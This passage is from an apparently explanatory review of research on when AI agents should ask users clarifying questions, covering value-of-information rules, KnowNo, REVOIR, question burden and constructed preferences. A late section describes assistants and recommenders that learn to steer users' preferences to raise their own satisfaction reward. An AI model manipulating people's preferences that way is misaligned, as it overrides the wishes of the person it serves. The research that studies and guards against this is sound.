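The best simpler rule changes as the penalty for asking rises, so a threshold chosen for one penalty would do badly at others. The value-of-information system needed no such tuning and outperformed the simpler rules at the three lower penalties. Dong and colleagues report that, across all their tasks, it matched or beat the best simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

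The system lost at the two highest costs in the table, and at 0.20 it would have done better to ask nothing. It must have overestimated the value of some questions, because an agent that knew each question's true value would never ask one that it expected to leave it worse off. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Picking the question with the highest of several rough estimates also tends to favour questions whose value the model has overestimated, which matters most when the cost per question is high.

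Thresholds remain common because they are easy to build. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, use one in an assistant that remembers a user's preferences for weeks. When a new statement contradicts a stored preference, she may have changed her mind, or be sarcastic, or the sentence may come from a document that an attacker has planted. The assistant asks her if the entropy of its belief about what to do is above a threshold. Hossain and colleagues also prove a condition under which asking beats every rule that never asks:

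κ + ε < e

Here e is the error rate of the best decision without asking, ε is the chance that the answer is wrong, and κ is the burden of the question as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. Suppose the health agent reads "no more running" and has a 30% chance of misjudging whether the user means it, while her answer to a question would have a 5% chance of misleading it. The agent should ask if the burden of the question is less than a quarter of the harm of a mistake. In practice, Hossain and colleagues chose the entropy threshold so that the assistant asks at most once in every twelve interactions. This limits interruptions, but the limit is the same whether the preference concerns reply length or a drug allergy.

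KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced the hand-picked threshold with one that has a statistical guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, which starts from past cases where the right action is known. If a model gave the right action a probability of at least 0.25 in 90% of those cases, the planner uses 0.25 as the cutoff and, in a new case, keeps every action that meets it. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the robot goes ahead if one action is left and asks for help if there are several. A health agent using this cutoff would keep two plans and ask if it had the original belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but would keep one and act if its belief were (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

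The right action then remains among the agent's options about 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all cases, so it could be much lower for unusual users. It also holds only if new cases resemble past ones. The guarantee does not limit the harm when the agent is wrong, and the agent would still ask a question when two plans are almost equally good.

Much of the later work tries to keep such systems from asking too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that if a model scores the options badly, the robot has to keep a large set of them to meet its guarantee, so it asks for help when it shouldn't need to. The paper proposes that the robot reason about unstated intents first. For example, if the robot is told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, it considers both left-handed and right-handed users before it scores the options. *CoFineLLM*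 (2025) instead fine-tunes the planner's language model to reduce the share of steps at which it needs help.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) guarantees, with a probability that the developer chooses, that a user's request is no longer ambiguous by the time a chatbot answers it. The higher the probability, the more clarification the chatbot has to ask for.

### When the user can correct a first attempt

The calculations so far assume that the interaction ends once the agent acts. Often, though, the user can look at a first attempt and say what is wrong with it, and the agent learns as much from her correction as it would have from her answer to a question.

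Suppose the agent drafts an endurance plan without asking. Half of users are heart-first and accept it. The other half lose d points, which includes the effort of explaining what they meant, and then get the plan that suits them. The two expected utilities are:

- ask the full question first: 7.82 − c
- act first and wait for a correction: 7.82 − 0.5 × d

If a first attempt is wrong for half of users, acting first is better when 0.5 × d is below c, where d is the loss from a wrong attempt and c is the loss from asking. If asking loses 1 point, the agent should act first whenever a wrong attempt loses less than 2. A wrong draft that takes a minute to read and reject might lose 0.5 points, which averages 0.25 across all users, a quarter of the loss from asking.

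Asking becomes the better choice when acting first could cause irreversible harm. Suppose the agent enrols the user in a running course that starts tomorrow, and a mobility-first user injures her knee. She can correct the agent and stop running, but her knee will still be injured. If she loses 30 points because the injury lasts long after an eight-week plan would have finished, and a mood-first user still loses only 0.5, the expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.15, so asking is much better. Even the agent that is 90% sure should ask, since its expected loss from acting first is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.53. The agent could also show the user the draft and enrol her only after she approves it.

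Corrections also depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. A mood-first user on the endurance plan may blame her job for another month of bad sleep. If only a fraction r of users with the wrong plan notice, the expected loss from acting first is

r × 0.5 × d + (1 − r) × 2.36

because the users who say nothing keep a plan that doesn't suit them. With d at 0.5 and c at 1, acting first is better only if at least 65% of them notice. A wrong time slot will pass that test easily, but a plan that slowly wears down someone's mood may not.

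### REVOIR: simulating both choices

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this comparison into a method for language models called REVOIR. It treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user, and takes these steps at each turn:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean. For "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", these could include the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. The model scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores become probabilities.
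2. It drafts an answer and rates it from 0 to 1 against each possible intent. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. It writes several candidate questions. For each question and each intent, it plays the user and replies, then updates its belief, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average rating minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply is the value of asking.
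4. If the user is able to correct an answer, it simulates her corrections in the same way and adds their expected benefit to the value of acting.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

For the fourth step, the version for factual questions uses an approximation:

value of acting = R + (1 − p) × (R′ − C)

R is the rating of the draft, R′ is the expected rating of a second draft after a correction, C is the cost of the correction, and p is the probability of the most likely intent. The factor 1 − p is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will need to correct the draft. In the health example it equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same 0.5 that multiplies d above. The estimate is rough because it is the same for every draft and doesn't account for mistakes that the user fails to notice.

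The user sets the penalty for long messages by saying how many words she is willing to read and write per message. Messages within those limits carry no penalty. Above a limit, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 100 words, a 150-word question carries a penalty of 0.5, which is half the difference between a useless answer and a perfect one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who knew which reading was right. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer and then when the user could correct it. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

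| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, limits of 100 and 50 words | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| Same system, using information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Same belief, asking until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Prompted to reason before asking or answering | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

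The scores are close together, and answering without asking anything got 0.495. REVOIR's advantage on this model was reaching a similar score with much less effort from the user. Once the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while each of the other methods in the table asked more. The entropy rule did worst because its calculation leaves out that a correction might take less effort than a tenth question. With two larger models, REVOIR also gave better answers than the prompted reasoners, which rarely asked anything.

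The second test used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare meals for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for people whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new people. A model from earlier research, fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

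Some of that gain came from the examples. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, though with about one-eleventh of the questions. Knowing what other people want helped, as it did in Bose and colleagues' work on learning which preferences go together. The test is also weak evidence about cases where asking carries a large penalty, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question close to zero to match the earlier work.

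On the factual questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often scored higher when simply asked for an answer than with any method that asked questions, including REVOIR. The model wrote long replies that covered several readings, such as a list of the actors who had played Santa in four versions of the story, and the scoring did not penalise length. Covering every reading is a sensible alternative to asking when the user only has to skim a list. A health agent could describe three plans in one message, but it would still need to know which one the user wanted before enrolling her.

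Simulated users may also make corrections look more necessary than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people judge a sample of the conversations, and these people would have accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user rejected. But REVOIR worked well even when users sometimes answered its questions with "Just go with your best guess", although its model of the user did not include such replies.

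REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss pairs of questions like the two about the swimming course. In the kitchen, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, unlike the robot that made the pie crust before asking about the filling. The formula for burden adds nothing for short messages, so ten brief questions count as no burden.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

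An agent that can start tasks on its own has a third option, which is to leave the user alone. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes how LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email, chose among the three. Whenever someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

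Suppose the health agent notices a yoga class and wonders whether to book it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes might be:

| | She wants the class | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that she wants the class, booking has an expected utility of p, asking has 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.8p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 33%, booking is best above 78%, and asking is best in between. The agent can therefore compare its estimate of p with these two thresholds instead of calculating expected utilities each time. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, they change when the stakes change.

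If the user is in a meeting and any question would reduce her utility by a further 0.2, there is no value of p at which the agent should ask. It should book the class if p is above 56% and otherwise leave her alone, or it could wait until the meeting ends. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help after opening a long message than a short one, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages. If the user did not reply to an offer, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

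LookOut also let users set the two thresholds, or the utilities behind them. That seems wise for a health agent too, since people differ in how much they mind questions and unwanted bookings.

Horvitz recommended designing software so that wrong guesses do little harm. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, so that even if the guess was wrong, the user was close to the right page. In the terms used above, this lowers d, so the agent can act more often without asking.

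### One person with many agents

Many people now run several agents at once, so a question from one agent can delay the answer to another. In Wang, Liu and Wang's *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), each agent needs one missing piece of information to finish its task. In each period, it can search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

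Suppose the health agent needs to know how much the user is willing to spend, and old receipts might show it. Each failed search makes the next less promising. If p is the probability that the information is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability:

p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Eventually the chance is too low to justify another search.

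Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, but the same agent with one piece of work left should ask at once, because it can do the work while the person answers. This raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting an agent keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, can have the same effect. In that example, the person answers more often, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. An agent that asks less therefore does not always make better use of the person's time.

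When several agents have questions for the same person, someone has to decide which question the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no scoring rule is always optimal if it scores each question by its urgency and by how likely the agent is to find the answer alone. In their example, task A is the most urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can settle it.

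| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, because delaying B does little harm. If C is also waiting, answering A first would probably delay both B and C. It is better to answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score computed for each task separately can't rank A above B in the first case and below it in the second.

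Checking every possible plan for a large group of tasks would take far too long. Wang and colleagues instead solve each task on its own and each pair of tasks exactly, which shows how much the two tasks in a pair delay each other by sharing one person. For two tasks that can do nothing but wait for an answer, this extra cost is

min(wᵢ, wⱼ) / a

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the costs of delaying each task by one period, and a is the probability that the person is available. If the delays cost 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, it comes to 2. The policy adds these extra costs to the costs of the separate tasks, and uses the total to compare its next moves.

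In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than when agents always asked, starting with the most urgent question, 29% lower than when they searched once and then asked, and 31% lower than when they asked in random order. Most of the saving came from choosing well between searching, working and asking for each task. Taking into account the effect of one task on another reduced the cost by only a further 1.1% on average, but by 12% with 48 tasks.

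A smaller test had language-model agents choose suppliers, with ten groups of four tasks in each setting. When searching took a lot of resources, coordination saved an average of 11% if the person was available only a quarter of the time, though the results varied widely, and nothing if the person was always available. Someone who has only a few agents and is free to answer their questions can probably manage without such a policy.

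Agents in this model never act on a guess and fix it later. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation, which matters a lot for tasks where a first draft is easy to correct.

### Putting a number on the cost of asking

All these methods need an estimate of how much a question burdens the person, and researchers often just choose a number. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question and describe this as a simplification. A fifth question in a row may well annoy people more than the first.

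Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden more closely. They charge each question

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy it is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both ratings. A question counts as worthwhile if the user has not already answered it, the agent cannot look the answer up, the task requires it, and the user is able to supply it. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1.4.

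They checked this formula with two annotators, who compared pairs of conversations containing equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The rating for worthwhile questions alone matched their judgments 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions matched only 57% of the time, little better than chance. This suggests that people mind needless questions more than long ones, and that a cost based on word counts, like REVOIR's, may be measuring the wrong thing. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, which may feel different from being interrupted.

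Zhang and colleagues then limited customer-service agents to one, two or three questions. Compared with no limit, this reduced the burden on the user by 73%, 52% and 36%, and lowered task scores by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points out of 100. Agents earned much of their score without asking anything, so the limits kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the points that asking added. Without a limit, questions after the third added about 1.8 points per unit of burden. A limit of three therefore benefits only users who would give up more than about 1.8 points to avoid one unit.

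They also adapted Dong and colleagues' method, but without a limit on questions, it did not reduce the burden on users at all. Under the same limits as the other agents, it chose less worthwhile questions and scored 4.6 points lower for the same burden. However, the adapted version measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not how much it would improve the result. Among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate with the ratings of how worthwhile the questions were. The experiment therefore shows that a simple limit can beat a poor estimate of a question's value, but not that it can beat the rule itself.

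The health example shows how misjudging the burden of a question can hurt the user. Suppose each question burdens her by 1 point, but the agent estimates 3. It asks nothing, and she misses a net gain of 0.86 points. Now suppose the burden is really 3 points, because each notification breaks her concentration at work, but the agent estimates 1. It asks 1.5 questions on average, which improve her plan by 2.36 points but burden her by 4.5, leaving her 2.14 points worse off than if it had asked nothing.

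An agent that wrongly stays silent loses at most the value of the information, which is 2.36 here, while the loss from wrongly asking has no upper limit because it grows with the actual burden of each question on the user. This is a good reason to combine the rule with a limit on the number of questions, at least until the agent knows how its user reacts to them. When a wrong action could do irreversible harm, the information may be worth far more than 2.36, and wrongly staying silent becomes more dangerous than wrongly asking.

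Other estimates can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues gave their policy false figures for how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the lowest possible, but in the worst case its cost was 10% above that minimum. In that case, the policy underestimated the person's availability and did worse than the version that ignored how one task affects another.

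A wrong belief about the user can do more damage than a wrong estimate of how much a question burdens them. If the health agent is 90% sure that someone puts heart health first when the evidence supports only 50%, it will value the full question at 0.48 instead of 2.36 and fail to ask it.

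## When people cannot yet say what they want

A user may answer a question wrongly because she misread it or said what she thought she ought to say. Suppose the health user names the dimension that matters most to her 70% of the time, and each of the other two 15% of the time. If she says "mobility", the probability that she is mobility-first rises only to 0.54. The agent's expected utility after hearing her answer is 6.67, compared with 7.82 if her answers were always right. Asking "Which matters most?" therefore gains 1.21 points, about half of the 2.36 gained from a perfect answer. If asking reduces her utility by 1.5 points, an agent that assumes perfect answers will still ask, and will leave her on average 0.29 points worse off than if it had acted at once.

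Asking the same question twice helps very little. Even if her mistakes are independent, the second answer adds only 0.14 points, because it rarely changes which plan is best. Making the question easier to answer helps more. If a short explanation of each dimension raised her accuracy from 70% to 90%, the question would gain 1.98 points, so the explanation would be worthwhile if the effort of reading it took away less than 0.77 points.

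Psychologists have found that people facing unfamiliar decisions may have no definite preference to measure. The calculations above assume that a preference exists, even if measurements of it are inaccurate.

### Preferences that form while people answer

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews experiments in which people's preferences changed with the method of asking, even though the methods should have given the same answer. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, each person chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But among those who chose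 the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

Random slips would have produced about as many reversals in the other direction, but there were fewer. Slovic's explanation is that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas when they choose, they pay more attention to the chances of winning and losing.

Economists resisted this finding because their theories assume that people have stable preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of experiments to discredit it, controlling for thirteen possible flaws, and found the same reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone choosing a health programme has few of these conditions to guide her.

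Another experiment bears directly on how an agent should measure weights. People compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people making a choice rely on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, while people supplying a number weigh the amounts more evenly.

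A health agent could run into the same problem. It may infer that the user puts a large weight on heart risk if it asks her to choose between plans, but a much smaller weight if it asks how much sleep she would give up for a given fall in risk. Asking more questions of the same form would only make it more confident in whichever weight it inferred first.

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute such effects to people's limited capacity to process information. People often have no well-defined preference to report, so they construct one with a strategy that depends on the task. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, add that nobody can know what they want in every situation, and that people build specific preferences from more basic values. On this view, an agent can still learn the user's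 basic values, which are stable. For example, the user may be certain that she never wants to depend on her children, but have no opinion about whether balance matters more than stamina.

Assistance games assume that a person's reward function is fixed before the first move and that she knows it. These assumptions fail if she forms part of her preference while answering the agent's questions. The agent may still settle on a single set of weights for the goal's dimensions, but its questions will have helped to produce them.

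Slovic reports two responses to this. The first is that designers of surveys about environmental policy should see themselves as architects who help build a defensible judgement, not as archaeologists who dig one up. The second comes from the philosopher MacLean, writing about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who informs a patient and lays out the options helps construct the patient's preferences, and MacLean argues that the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating, but offers no simple rules for how.

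People do sometimes know what they want. Slovic applies the theory to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery or a career. But if the agent asks the user when she likes to go to bed, she can just say. The agent therefore needs to know which preferences she already has and how to help her form the others.

### What people can state, what they have to see and what they need explained

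Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, criticise AI agents for treating every user as an expert who could answer any question about what she wants. They borrow a classification from economics that sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs before she can judge them. The health examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Kind of feature | Health example | What helps a person form a preference |
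|---|---|---|
| Search: she can state what she wants | Bedtime | A question |
| Experience: she has to see it | A type of exercise, such as water aerobics | Examples |
| Credence: she needs it explained | The side effects of a drug | An explanation |

A user who has never been to a water aerobics class can't say how much she would enjoy it, but a video of one might be enough for her to tell. If she is choosing between a drug that may cause a cough and one that may cause swollen ankles, a video won't help, because she needs to know how common each effect is, how long it lasts and whether it is dangerous.

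Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Participants saw a direct question about each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer, say they didn't care, or say they were unsure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Nobody could settle all ten without help, and 44% of participants asked for both kinds of help at some point. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

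Every feature of the sweater except the gender it was for fell into different categories for different people. A health agent therefore cannot use one fixed list for everyone. For example, someone whose mother took the drug for years may be able to say right away what she thinks of its side effects.

The study was small, and its participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. It counted a preference as formed whenever someone typed an answer, which does not show that the person would give the same answer a week later. But it counted someone who read an explanation and concluded that she didn't care as a failure, even though the explanation had helped her decide.

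Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's history, and at first knows only a few of the things she wants in it. The agent can talk to her for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

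Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received a shopper's full preferences at the start, but the pair succeeded 27.6% of the time when they had to work together for five turns. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any of the three domains. Much of the difficulty comes from unformed preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could state any preference when asked, and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some of them.

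In the transcripts, all the models asked questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, so the shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on them. The models tended to describe items by the features the shopper had already mentioned. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had clearly said, and the model ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced the models' item descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 36% to 46%.

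People with unformed preferences are also worse at judging the result. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target item in its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. This is a problem for the advice to act first and let the user correct a draft, because a user who knows nothing about side effects can't tell a good plan for her medication from a bad one.

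All five models are now out of date, and newer ones may explain more. The simulated shoppers are also easier to help than real people. They form a preference after a single mention, never forget it or change their minds, and supply facts that real people leave out. Some features are in odd categories because the researchers sorted them by purchase statistics. For instance, a book's author counts as something every reader needs explained.

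A deeper limitation is that each shopper's preferences come from a target set before the conversation starts, so she discovers what she wants rather than constructing it in Slovic's sense. The examples an agent shows her can't change what she wants. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents leave people uninformed, but it can't detect an agent that pushes them towards a particular choice.

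### Learning by trying

Some preferences form only with experience. A user may learn less from a description of a yoga class, or even a video, than from going to one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help someone who is still finding out what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different unknown rates. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls that arm or another one. The robot sees her suggestions, but only she sees the reward.

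If she already knows what she likes and only occasionally suggests the wrong arm, the robot can easily help her by pulling the arm she has suggested most often. Over time, it will make only a limited number of mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that the same strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning what she likes.

Suppose yoga would suit the user on 80% of days and swimming on 60%, but she has tried neither. If she tries each once, there is a 12% chance that the yoga class is bad and the swim is good. If she then always asks for whichever has gone better so far, she will never ask for yoga again, because its success rate will stay at zero while swimming's will always be higher. An agent that treats her requests as settled preferences will keep booking swimming, though yoga would suit her more often.

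If an agent knows that a person is still learning what she likes, it can book her an occasional yoga class so that she can try it. Chan and colleagues consider a person who most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. They prove that a robot can make her average loss shrink towards zero by having her retry every option from time to time, but less and less often. They also trained a robot that could either act or let the person act. It learned to try all the options first so that she could see what they were like, then let her choose while it watched, and finally stick with what she seemed to like best.

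In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot with the right model of how the person learned reduced her losses for all four kinds of imperfect learner. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences was worse than no robot for four of the five kinds of learner tested. A robot with the wrong model of how she learned could also do harm.

The easiest person to help was one who learned poorly alone. She repeated an option after a good result and switched after a bad one, so a single bad day could make her leave her favourite class. But the robot could tell from each suggestion exactly how the last round went. With its help, she lost 3.5 points over the 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 that the best learner lost without help.

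A health agent can get the same information by asking "How was the class?" after each session. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) studies a version in which the robot observes what kind of reward each option gives. The robot can then see how much an option's results vary, which matters for someone who prefers a reliably decent class to one that is sometimes wonderful and sometimes miserable.

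The people in these experiments were all simulated, and each arm's average reward stayed the same throughout. With real exercise, enjoyment can change, and a beginner may hate her first five swimming lessons and love the sixth. The agent also has to weigh the downside of trying something. An unwanted yoga class wastes an evening, but nobody should try a drug just to find out whether they mind the side effects.

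### How questions steer the answer

If people form preferences during a conversation, whoever runs the conversation influences those preferences. A question that offers heart health, mood and mobility as options suggests that these are what matters, and a user who cares most about company may convince herself that she wants one of them instead. Opening with facts about heart attacks could have a similar effect.

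People also infer what an agent thinks from the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows its user wants the dishes stacked but does not know how high to carry them. The question that would give it the most information compares a low path that ends with stacked dishes and a high path that does not. The user wrongly concludes from this question that the robot is still confused about stacking. Their method scores each question both by the information it would give the robot and by how well it reveals what the robot has learned, so both options end with stacked dishes and differ only in height. In simulations and user studies, robots using this method learned as quickly as those that chose questions for information alone. A health agent that has heard about the user's knee should likewise avoid asking her to compare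 two plans that would both hurt it.

The agent can partly check whether it is influencing the person's answers by asking about the same trade-off in two ways, once as a choice between plans and once as an amount to fill in. If the answers agree, she probably has a view. If they conflict, it would be better to show her both and let her think about why they differ than to average them, which would hide the conflict. This takes more of her time, so it makes sense for a decision about surgery but not for one about a gym timetable.

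Checks like these rely on the agent trying to avoid steering her, but its objective may reward steering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a health assistant. Alice asks it to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. But if its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may also learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

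The paper models this by letting the person's reward function change along with the world. The agent's action a affects both the next state s′ and the next reward function θ′:

T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a)

The three exercise plans show how an agent can gain an incentive to steer a user's preferences. A heart-first user on her best plan gets 7.7 points, while a mobility-first user gets 8.0. An agent rewarded for satisfaction therefore gains 0.3 points a week if it can persuade a heart-first user that her knees matter most and move her to the gentle programme. By her original weights, that programme is worth only 4.5. If the persuasion annoys her and loses the agent 1 point in the first week, its gains exceed that loss by the fifth. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of problems. If permanently changing someone's preferences leads to higher average satisfaction than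 leaving them alone, an agent that plans far enough ahead and maximises her satisfaction at each moment will always change them.

Optimizing over a shorter period would remove the incentive in this example, but it can create others. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, because its objective doesn't include the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a weakness in each.

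| What the agent tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Her preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Her preferences at the start | It holds her to wishes she may have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have developed without the agent | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
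| Her current preferences, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences at the next step only | It is less capable, and can still manipulate her |
| Preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which those are |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

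Satisfying a person's original preferences can change her, so holding to them may not be the agent's safest choice, even though it then gains nothing directly by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

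The last row of the table is a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU_θ is its expected utility according to the reward function θ. Suppose the user's present routine scores 4 on every dimension, and she could come to have the weights of any of the three types. Only the gentle programme passes, because it is worth at least 4.5 to all of them. If her present routine scores 5, no plan passes and the agent has to leave her alone, even if she is heart-first and endurance training would be worth 7.7 to her.

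Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the approach in the fourth row in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on users' click records to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. For comparison, they estimated how preferences would drift under random recommendations. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users towards the same tastes, and one trained for immediate engagement did so less. Adding a penalty for moving preferences away from this estimated drift reduced the manipulation and still kept users engaged. The method can penalise harmless changes, and it relies on an assumption about how clicks reflect preferences. It also needs records from many users, which an agent helping one person with her knee may not have.

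A ban on influence would also rule out some of the help that people need. In the 2024 model, beliefs are part of what the agent can change, so explaining a drug's side effects counts as influence, as does booking a yoga class for someone who has given up on yoga. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one. A friend in the assistant's position would probably remind Alice what she had asked for and why, then order the burger if she still wanted it.

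## Training language models to ask

A developer can make an agent calculate whether to ask a question, or can train its language model to ask good questions without a separate calculation. The usual way of training chat assistants tends to discourage such questions.

### Why ratings discourage questions

Suppose raters compare two replies to "Help me get healthier." One is a full endurance plan, and the other is the question "Which matters most to you: heart, mood and sleep, or mobility and pain?" The plan looks helpful, but the benefit of the question would appear only in the next reply, which the raters never see. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this way of comparing replies is why language models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

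Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of comparisons used to train assistants, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As they trained a model on these comparisons, the points where it asked clarifying questions matched the points where human supporters had asked them less and less closely. Models that other researchers had trained on human ratings showed a similar decline in follow-up questions, clarifications and acknowledgements taken together.

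When GPT-3.5 was told to ask more follow-up questions, the share of its replies that contained them rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. However, it still often asked them in the wrong places.

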